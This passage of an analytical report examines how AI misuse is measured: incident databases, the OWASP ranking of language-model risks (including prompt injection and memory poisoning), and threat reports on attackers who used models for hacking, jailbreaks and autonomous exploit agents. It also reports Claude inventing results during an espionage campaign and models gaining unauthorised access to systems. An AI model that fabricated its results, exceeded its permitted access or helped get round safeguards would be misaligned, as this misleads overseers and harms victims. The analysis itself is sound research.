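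One partial correction is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share removes the effect of growing interest in AI generally, but it still reflects journalism more directly than harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats changes in the monitor's data as changes in the proportion of media coverage that different themes receive.

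### Estimating a trend step by step

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating changes in risk from changes in exposure. It starts with a precisely worded monitoring question with four parts:

- the subject, meaning who or what is at risk;
- the opportunity, meaning what exposes them to the harm;
- the risk event, meaning the harm to be counted;
- the timeframe.

For the grandson call, the question might be how many people over 70 in Britain (subject) who receive a scam call in a cloned voice (opportunity) send money (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe). The answer would change if the analyst counted attempted transfers instead of completed ones, or all adults instead of those over 70. Writing the question down forces the analyst to make these choices before looking at the numbers.

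The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods. The framework sorts the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

1. Direct measurement: an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes, gives the figure.
2. Proxy measures: the analyst combines several partial sources. Incident databases can supply a minimum for harm, provided that somebody has removed the duplicates and composite stories.
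3. Expert judgement: no public data support even a rough estimate, so specialists suggest a plausible range.
4. Abstention: the experts cannot agree, or their range is so wide that the highest value is more than 100 times the lowest.

We can be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates, so good data on harm cannot make up for a guess about exposure. Declining to give a result is also a finding, because a government or a funder can learn from it which data are missing.

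Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure in each period. The analyst compares its direction with that of exposure itself and arrives at one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising or flat | rising | urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | rising | falling or flat | continued monitoring |
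| Concentrating | falling | rising or flat | protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | falling or flat | falling | existing measures continue |

Self-driving cars are labelled "mitigating", as is the invented example above, even though its cases of harm rose by half. The labels describe direction, not scale. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an already widespread "concentrating" harm may deserve more attention than an "escalating" one that is still rare.

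Because the estimates are rough, the analyst also assigns each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of possible values and calculates how often each trajectory results, with an adjustment when the direction of a trend is in doubt. For self-driving cars, the probability of "mitigating" was 91 per cent. For chatbots and self-harm, where the researchers had to extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to other companies' products, it was 59 per cent, with a 32 per cent chance that the data could not support any classification. These percentages depend on the uncertainty factors, which the analysts chose by judgement.

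Incomplete reporting is less of a problem when comparing two periods than when estimating a total. If a database catches 1 per cent of cases in both years, the missing 99 per cent don't affect the trend. But the comparison works only if the share of cases caught stays the same. In the invented example, the chance that a case was reported doubled. An analyst who used reports as the measure of harm would see reports and exposure both triple and conclude that the risk had stayed the same, when it had halved. The framework corrects for wider use of AI, but a change in reporting needs a separate estimate, which is seldom available for AI misuse.

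### Cyberattacks on large financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks. They looked at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees that are targeted with AI-enabled attacks, and asked how many suffer a data breach each year. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, because those periods matched the ones that Verizon, an American telecoms company, uses in its annual study of data breaches.

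Incident databases contributed almost nothing because they had too few matches to show a trend. The AI Incident Database had one match in the earlier year and two in the later one, and the OECD's monitor had three and four.

Verizon had far more cases, but the trend depended on which organisations were counted. Breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300, while those at large organisations fell from 117 to 50. The researchers suspected that the fall was mostly noise, since the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year. Verizon's data also didn't include the victim's size in about 70 per cent of the sector's breaches, so the count for large organisations may have missed many of them.

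Among large firms, about 87 per cent of recorded incidents were confirmed breaches in the earlier year, and 96 per cent in the later one. Large banks are unlikely to fail against nearly every attack. They probably deal with unsuccessful attacks internally, so Verizon's contributors hear only about the successful ones.

None of these sources separated breaches that involved AI from those that didn't, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI in some way. Their definition included any use of AI in support of an attack, even polishing a phishing email, so the assumption may be reasonable for 2025. It is less convincing for the earlier period, which began in November 2023, because they report little concrete evidence of AI use until early 2024. The assumption also turns a question about AI into one about data breaches in general, so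 the answer could not show any uplift from AI.

Exposure was even harder to estimate, because the researchers found no source for the total number of AI-enabled attacks on these firms, including failed and unnoticed ones. They estimated that between 1,500 and 2,500 financial firms worldwide were large enough to qualify, but that is the number of possible targets. It probably changes little from year to year, while the number of attacks on each target could change enormously.

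The researchers labelled the case "unclassifiable" because they had no usable trend for harm or exposure. The problem may still be serious and growing, and they thought it likely that both the use of AI and the total number of attacks had increased. They suggested that government authorities might be able to do better, since financial firms have to disclose breaches to them. Trends in other deliberate harms, such as deepfake investment scams, which were also unclassifiable, are hard to measure for the same reason: attackers don't disclose what they do, and failed attacks rarely leave a public record.

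### When experts and incident records disagree

Researchers can also compare incident data with expert opinion. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most important risks in applications built on language models, and published its 2026 list in August. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by two leaders of the project (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), compares the experts' ranking with records of real cases.

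About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 records into the same 20 categories, then used a statistical model to correct the counts for sorting errors. The biggest disagreements were these:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in incident data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 |
| Exploiting the interface between a model and its tools | 7 | 16 |
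| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90 per cent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance.

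Both rankings can still be useful. The experts judged what software developers should guard against, while the records contain problems that somebody found and wrote down. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection appears less often in the records because developers already defend against it. If they are right, exposure is huge, but harm per exposure is low as long as the defences hold. A developer who removed the defences because prompt injection ranked twelfth in the records would soon help to raise its rank.

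Memory poisoning and attacks on tool interfaces are newer, so public records may not yet reflect how often they occur. For threats like these, expert judgement is a better early warning than a count of past cases, though it is much easier to get wrong.

Misinformation ranks high in the data largely because one of the sources, a database of AI controversies called AIAAIC, contains many news stories about deepfakes. Deepfakes can do harm without revealing any flaw that the developer of a language-model application could fix. The same is true of the use of language models as weapons, the category closest to misuse, which had 863 records. A software team would learn more from the experts than from the incident ranking, which is more useful for understanding harm to the public.

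The incident ranking also has serious weaknesses. Of the 6,639 records, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability record describes a flaw, which researchers may have found and fixed before any attacker used it, so "twelfth in incidents" doesn't mean twelfth in attacks. The models also sorted the records unreliably. In the worst category, only 13 per cent of the records they put there belonged. One person checked 1,200 records and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. Recent news and the previous year's list may have influenced the experts. For the combined ranking, Lambros and Wilson gave the expert vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter.

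### What companies have to report

Crash reporting made the self-driving car estimate possible, so an obvious remedy for the gaps in AI incident data is to make reporting compulsory. A few laws now require it. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the scope of these laws, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the current European timetable for high-risk systems.

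| Law | Who reports | What they report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk AI systems | serious incidents, mainly to national authorities | since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | a handful of leading AI developers | catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | since January 2026 |
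| New York's RAISE Act | a handful of leading AI developers | catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | from January 2027 |

The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some categories and 2 August 2028 for others, so the duty to report under Article 73 took effect well before the rules it was meant to accompany.

These laws will add little to the public record. Neither American law requires companies to publish their incident reports. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and no authority has a mandate to combine or publish them. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones.

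The laws are also poorly suited to catching misuse. They require reports from companies that supply AI, but the people most likely to know about a scam are the victim, the bank and the police. If a scammer clones a voice on his own computer, no provider has anything to report. Article 73 would usually not cover the case anyway, because it applies to "high-risk" AI, which mostly means AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

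Article 55 comes closer, since it covers the kind of general-purpose model that hackers misuse, and the provider often holds the telemetry. But the provider has to report only "serious" incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the legal definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The American thresholds are higher still, and even the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude could fail to qualify legally as a catastrophe. The public learned about that campaign because Anthropic chose to announce it.

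## What do the threat reports of AI companies and security firms show?

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from threat reports, in which AI companies and security firms describe attackers they have detected. The best reports show in detail what an attacker asked a model to do and what the model did. Threat reports are poor evidence of how common such attacks are, because companies detect only some attackers and choose which of those cases to publish.

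### From a flagged account to a published case

An AI company's records cover only people who use its models. Anthropic finds suspicious accounts through automated safeguards, its own investigators, and sometimes tips from outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a tip from a project called All Eyes on Wagner. The tip led the company to a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station.

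Investigators then work out what the user was doing, ban the account and share what they have learned with authorities and other companies. Finally, the company picks some of the cases for publication. Some attackers drop out of view at every step:

| Step | Attackers who drop out |
|---|---|
| The attacker uses the company's model | those who use a rival's model, a model on their own computer, or no AI |
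| Software or a tip flags the account | those whose requests look harmless one by one |
| Investigators judge the use malicious | those who pass for security testers or students |
| Investigators reconstruct the attack | those who left too little activity to interpret |
| The company publishes the case | those whose methods are routine or already well known |

The biggest gap in these reports is probably the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer getting any record of it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a group linked to China that attacked American medical facilities and ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into. Google, which reported the case, can learn about attacks that don't involve its own model, Gemini, because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins. A company that had only its own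 customers' prompts would have missed this one. If a provider's safeguards drive attackers to open-weight models, its reports may show misuse falling when the attackers have only switched models.

The number of accounts also differs from the number of attackers. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Other attackers have no account of their own. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so the activity blended in with the key owners' activity. Attackers can also be wrong about which model they used. One criminal group sold cheap "Claude access" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

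Security firms usually start with a victim's computers or a suspicious file, so they can see the damage but often have to guess at the role of AI. Evidence is strongest when someone can connect a group's use of AI to a particular attack. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives an example. An unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular email accounts, and shortly afterwards Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. A Chinese group that used Gemini to research people in Pakistan later pursued similar targets there, but Google did not see it attack the people it had looked up. This link is weaker because the group might have chosen the same kind of target anyway.

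### Anthropic's report of September 2026

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). The company warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases therefore show what attackers have managed to do with Claude, but not what the usual attacker does.

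Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Its cases include some striking figures:

- A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- The hacktivist pursued 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and got inside at least 14.
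- The same person built a search engine that combined tens of millions of leaked records with newly stolen ones, so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

Speed and scale are easy to recognise in these cases, but depth is harder to identify. The search engine may be an example of depth, since it made stolen data more harmful to the people the data described.

None of these figures measures uplift by itself, because there is no comparison group without AI. Anthropic relies instead on its investigators' judgement of what attackers could have done before. For example, they think several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The investigators are well placed to judge this, but the company had picked these cases for being unusual.

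Selection may also explain a disagreement about skill. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Cisco Talos studied logs that hackers had left exposed and found that existing skill still largely determined what people achieved with AI. Both could be right about the attackers they studied. A novice who spends a week failing to repair a broken tool is unlikely to appear among a company's most notable cases, but his logs may well be found on an open server. Several people in Anthropic's cases were also far from novices. One espionage operation included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Another case involved a Russian group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, which has long been known for state espionage.

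News stories about autonomous hacking could easily omit two qualifications that Anthropic makes. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Humans also directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so the amount of work that AI did is a poor guide to the harm. None of the operations depended on a wholly new kind of attack. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched systems and phishing, as earlier attackers had, but with much less labour.

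Anthropic can see someone plan an influence campaign and write the material, but it can't see what happens after the campaign goes live. To judge the reach of the nine influence operations in the report, it relies on public research and rates each one on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories run from content confined to one community to content with very wide exposure. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but the operation reached only category two because hardly anybody outside its own network seemed to engage with the sites. The propaganda for the Central African radio station reached category four, largely because the station broadcast it every day.

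### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic has also published something closer to statistics. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number banned for such activity in that period was higher.

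The researchers summarized what the user of each account had done, then matched the actions in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against computer systems. ATT&CK groups specific techniques under 14 broad tactics, such as gaining entry or avoiding detection. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the attacker seemed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security specialists more often multiply such factors, which gives zero if any factor is zero. An invented account that scores 30 for the attacker, 25 for the model's help and 0 for impact, because nobody has found a victim, would get 55 by adding but 0 by multiplying. The researchers preferred adding because they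 wanted to notice people who had built working malware but not yet used it. They accepted the tradeoff that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and that a "high-risk" account may have harmed nobody.

The main findings were these:

| Finding | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Used AI to write malware | 560 of 832 (67.3%) |
| Used AI to avoid detection | 84.4% |
| Used AI to move deeper into a network after breaking in | 54 of 832 (6.5%) |
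| Rated medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Rated medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

Most people therefore used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it inside a victim's network. Those who did scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was also a poor guide to its risk, since the median was 16 but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

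The rise from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent is the hardest result to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. They also point to a change in attackers' behaviour, but it was modest. Use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent and use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent, while the most common techniques stayed much the same all year. If many of the accounts studied scored just below the boundary between low and medium risk, a small general increase in scores could have moved many of them over it. The selection of accounts could also have contributed. If attackers gave Claude longer tasks in the second half of the year, they left more detail, and accounts with more detail were more likely to be included in the study.

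The researchers also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a rising share of risky accounts within a selected group doesn't establish it, because that number could have fallen while the share rose.

The study also cannot show what share of all attackers use AI, because it includes only people who used Anthropic's models. It leaves out attackers who used other companies' models, those who used none and those nobody caught. The finding that 67.3 per cent used AI to write malware applies only to accounts that Anthropic detected, banned and understood. The low figure for work inside networks may mean that attackers had little use for AI at that stage, or that they switched to a model without safeguards.

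Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches included some of these results, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Guru and colleagues explain that they gave Verizon 11 months of data, then added a twelfth month for their own study. Similar figures in Verizon's report and the study therefore describe the same accounts. Verizon's breach data come from many organisations, but these figures on attackers' use of AI came from one model provider.

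### What Google had and had not seen during 2026

Google's threat researchers publish their tracker about once a quarter. Unusually, they often state what they have not yet observed, so readers can check how long each statement remained true.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first malware it had found that gets code from a language model while running. In February 2026, the group reported that state-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and repair code. It had not seen any of these hackers gain a breakthrough capability. Criminals were showing interest in AI agents, and a seller was advertising a tool for running them, but Google had no evidence that anyone was using the tool's advertised capabilities in real attacks.

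The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that a suspected Chinese group used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. It also describes the attack code mentioned earlier, which had tutorial-style comments. This was the first zero-day exploit that the researchers believed an attacker had developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers.

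Google had "high confidence" that AI had played a role. Besides the tidy code, the researchers found a severity score that seemed to be made up. I would give the score more weight than the tidiness, since human programmers often write tidy code but have little reason to invent an official-looking score for their own attack. The type of flaw was also consistent with AI use. It came from the software developer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and Google thinks language models are better than conventional scanners at spotting such mistakes.

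The exploit was less powerful than "zero-day" may suggest, because it only worked if the attacker already had a valid password. No victim is known. The criminals planned to attack many targets, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' own errors probably hindered them. So the case is good evidence that criminals prepared an attack with AI, but not that AI-made zero-days were doing damage in May.

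The September edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, described a successful attack. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials from other organisations. AI agents ran the scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without constant supervision. The campaign took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names the attacker as TeamPCP, a group known for tampering with open-source software.

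Google considered speed and independence the important features of the attack, since the hacking techniques were old. As with Anthropic's three-hour break-in, the uplift from AI in this six-hour attack depends on how long the same group would have taken without it. A report can also come out months after the attack it describes. According to CyberInsider, this break-in took place in the second quarter of the year, so readers learned in September about something that attackers could already do by June.

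In September, Google reported that it had still not seen anyone run a fully autonomous system that found zero-days and used them against real targets. A Chinese espionage group had tried to build an agent that could study a target and choose its own actions, but had not succeeded.

*Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, published ten weeks later, describes an exposed server Google had found with a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The system compares popular web software before and after each security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack on it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the process with no human involved. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, presents this as what had been missing in September.

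That is only partly right. According to CyberInsider, what was missing in September was the autonomous discovery and use of zero-days. The system on the server attacked flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, and it relied on the fixes to find them. This is still dangerous, because many organisations install updates late, but it is easier than finding an unknown flaw. The finding didn't overturn the narrower statement from September.

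Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes further and describes an attack without a human "at any stage of the intrusion", but the evidence he reports is more limited. Investigators found stolen data on the server that pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites, as well as separate scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. The operator had evidently broken into real organisations, but finding stolen data next to the automated system doesn't establish that the system stole it. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a comment in the settings file describing the system as a "pilot". The attribution to Russian speakers also comes from comments in the code, which a careful attacker could fake. Google did not name a group or a state.

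Other figures in the November coverage should be read with similar care. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had used in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may be one reason for the increase, but a count of zero-days doesn't show who found them or how. A count of published exploits would be worse evidence. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

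Google also noted that the new automated systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave plenty of traces. These traces help defenders, but because investigators are more likely to catch such systems than stealthier ones, published cases may make attackers' AI look clumsier than it is. If the systems become stealthier, as Google expects, they will be harder to detect, and the number of reported cases may fall.

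When a company reports that it hasn't observed a kind of misuse, the statement covers only what that company can see of attackers, and another company may already have reported it. In February Google had no evidence that the advertised agents were in use, although three months earlier Anthropic had announced a large espionage campaign run by an AI agent. In May Google had still not found influence content made with Gemini in public circulation, though it had found videos in which Russian propagandists seemed to have cloned journalists' voices. Anthropic later found a word-for-word match between text Claude had written and a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa.

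### The disputed espionage campaign

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-known and most disputed case of AI-run hacking. The company said that Claude Code, its programming agent, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. Anthropic also admitted that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

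Security researchers complained that the announcement contained too little technical evidence. Anthropic had not published any "indicators of compromise", such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, which threat reports commonly list so that other firms can check their own records for the same attacker. Critics could not confirm the targets, the link to China or how much of the work the model had done, and some suspected that the company was advertising its product's abilities.

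Part of this complaint has a reasonable answer. Guru and colleagues later explained that the attackers had connected Claude Code to existing open-source tools for security testing. Fingerprints of those tools would have been of limited use, because legitimate testers run the same software. Internet addresses might have been more useful for a short time. Indicators would also have done little to settle the argument about autonomy. A victim's records may show a rapid series of commands, but only Anthropic's own logs could show whether a person or a model chose them.

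In the June study, the researchers credited the attackers with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used, but gave them the maximum score of 100. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software around the model that let it carry out one stage after another and choose what to do next. The researchers also state that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. This account is fuller than the earlier one, but it comes from the same company and relies on the same records.

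The figure of 80 to 90 per cent would be hard to interpret even with full access to the logs, because it describes a share of the work. An agent that sends thousands of routine commands can do most of the work while a person makes the few choices that determine the outcome. The caveat in Anthropic's September report, that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, also applies to the 2025 campaign.

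Later cases have made the basic claim much more believable. According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated in 2026 had adopted the same method, helped by free software such as PentAGI, which provides much of what the method requires. Google independently found an attacker using a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert in November about ARTEX, another free tool of this kind, which attackers had been using since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. The logs recovered by Talos and OALABS show agents doing similar work. The evidence that attackers can get a model to do these things now comes from several organisations with different sources.

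However, the later evidence doesn't settle what happened in 2025, because models improved a great deal in the following year. An attack that was practical in August 2026 may have worked less well in September 2025.

Anthropic has since become more open with technical evidence. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for many of its cases, and one case can be partly checked against outside research. In that case, the Russian espionage group tampered with hotel internet services to infect guests' devices. Anthropic points out that Microsoft's threat researchers had described the same method in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's work supports the account of the attack on hotel guests, but the evidence for Claude's part in the operation still comes from Anthropic's own records.

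### The companies' interests

The firms that publish threat reports have something to sell. Google offers security services, and the web page of its tracker invites readers to request a demonstration. The tracker's May edition also promoted Google's AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. SecurityWeek observes that Google both makes a model that attackers use and sells protection against them. An AI company can use a threat report to show that it is vigilant, and a frightening case also shows how capable its model is. But reports can also embarrass the company, because it has to admit that criminals found its product useful.

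These interests probably affect which cases companies choose and how they describe them more than the basic facts. A company that shares its findings with governments and competitors would take a serious risk by inventing an attack, but hardly any by choosing the most dramatic case or calling it a "threshold". Sweeping statements by experts also carry hardly any risk. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is an assumption rather than a measurement, though it may be a sensible one for someone defending a network.

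I would trust a company's statement more readily when it doesn't suit the company. Anthropic has little to gain by reporting that most of the influence material it found drew almost no real audience, or that humans directed some of the worst break-ins. Google's remark that most of the October exploits did not work also makes the threat look smaller. Anthropic has more to gain by reporting that, apart from one case of distillation, it found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It credits its safeguards, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their use better. Google's belief that the criminals behind the zero-day had not used Gemini also suits the company, and only Google can check it.

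The reports are still useful despite these interests, because nobody else holds the prompts and there would be very little evidence without them. But some of their claims deserve more confidence than others. A detailed account of one attack, with indicators that other firms can check, is good evidence of observed use. Claims about uplift deserve less confidence, and claims about trends deserve even less unless the company explains how its detection changed over the same period.

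Companies could make their reports far more useful without revealing anything that helps attackers. They could publish how many accounts they flagged, investigated and banned in each period, and how many bans involved real attacks. They could also let outside testers open accounts and imitate known attackers, then report how many the safeguards caught. That would give a rough estimate of how likely the safeguards are to detect misuse, at least of the kinds the testers imitated. Outside review has some precedent. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A similar review of a threat report could examine the cases the company left out as well as those it published.

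## How far have ordinary cybercriminals taken up AI?

Threat reports focus on attackers who stood out. Most cybercriminals are less remarkable, and many discuss their work on forums that anyone can join. By mid-2026, AI coding tools had become common among them but had done little for beginners, and few users seemed to be earning more.

The fullest evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a paper by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. It describes two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the "stand-alone complex", one person buys a package of AI agents that does the work of a gang. In "vibercrime", criminals adopt AI tools piecemeal and their business carries on much as before. The name comes from vibe coding, which means asking a model for software in plain language without paying much attention to the code it writes. The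 researchers found traces of both, in less dramatic forms than the names suggest.

### How the researchers studied the forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and found 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. This total overstates how much criminals talked about AI, because a single matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

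The researchers then used topic modelling, in which software groups texts by similarity. It produced 122 topics, and they identified 11 as being about AI. They never counted more than 100 threads a month in these topics. That is probably an undercount, because the software failed to fit 43.7 per cent of the threads on six boards devoted to AI into any topic.

Two of the researchers also read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model picked as relevant to vibe coding or hacking. One of the two later read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were essential because the model's selection alone would have been badly misleading. It was full of long conversations about coding and missed far more common uses of AI.

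### What criminals used AI for up to the end of 2025

AI helped most in schemes that already depended on volume. Search-engine fraudsters fill websites with cheap text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. One suggested copying a directory of local doctors and having a language model turn each listing into sentences, so that automated checks wouldn't flag the pages for having too little content. Another used ChatGPT only to expand paragraphs he had written, which he thought was safer than publishing wholly machine-written posts. Google's AI summaries were drawing readers away from such sites, and the fraudsters responded by using AI to publish more pages, each of which earned less.

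People who ran social media bots used AI to make the accounts behave less mechanically. Romance scammers used it to write to more victims at once, or to make a few conversations more convincing. One seller of fake sexual content claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, to appear on video calls using a deepfake. Other scammers complained that they were losing targets because lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and that the remaining targets had become more suspicious.

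All of this is self-reported, but the complaints are more believable than the boasts, since a scammer gains little by telling rivals that a method has stopped working.

AI helped much less with hacking. People who could already program said it saved them time on routine code, often in their legitimate jobs. It replaced searching the web for error messages and copying from reference sheets, though they spent some of the saved time checking the model's work. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next, and mostly kept using ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that such opponents would give a security analyst little work.

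The forums were also full of talk about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards and often as specially trained for crime. Many people asked for free access, and some posted excited reports that a chatbot would discuss illegal subjects. Hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". (The researchers altered the wording of quotations to protect users' identities.)

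*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) found a similar pattern in 163 threads from the first seven months of 2025, drawn from 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 13 threads, while ChatGPT appeared in 32. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, many of the criminal products simply passed customers' requests to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards.

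Jailbreaks became harder to find, and by late 2024 forum users were complaining that most worked for only a few days or a week. Models that people run on their own computers don't have this problem, but users found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hold back large-scale misuse by beginners, even though determined people can get round them. Safeguards probably matter less to skilled criminals, who can avoid needing a jailbreak by breaking a project into harmless-looking programming tasks.

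### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads from the new period. They found that vibe coding, mainly with Claude, had taken off in the criminal underground from January, at about the same time as in the legitimate software industry.

The language model picked 548 of the 575 threads in the new reading sample, which is a weakness because the same method had exaggerated the importance of coding in the earlier sample. However, the finding is supported by a separate count, which showed a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026. Some of that rise may come from fraudsters offering fake Claude subscriptions to other criminals, as these offers also became more common.

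Cybercriminals still needed skill as AI use spread. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and more people reported AI-written projects that had become too tangled to maintain. Most of the code was still generic software that illegal businesses needed. Forum users who discussed AI agents mostly wanted them for dull administrative work and for running bots.

The tools also didn't make many people rich. A typical user announced that he had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that he couldn't make money from it. Prices for software services were falling because everyone else had the same tools. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* announced the study before the researchers added the 2026 data, so it is out of date on adoption. Its point that the tools mainly help skilled people still holds.

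AI may also increase cybercrime without any criminal using it, an effect that would not appear in records of AI use in attacks. Forum users were increasingly worried about losing legitimate programming jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud and hacking, and that this may turn out to be AI's largest effect on cybercrime.

### Why a laboratory success may not spread

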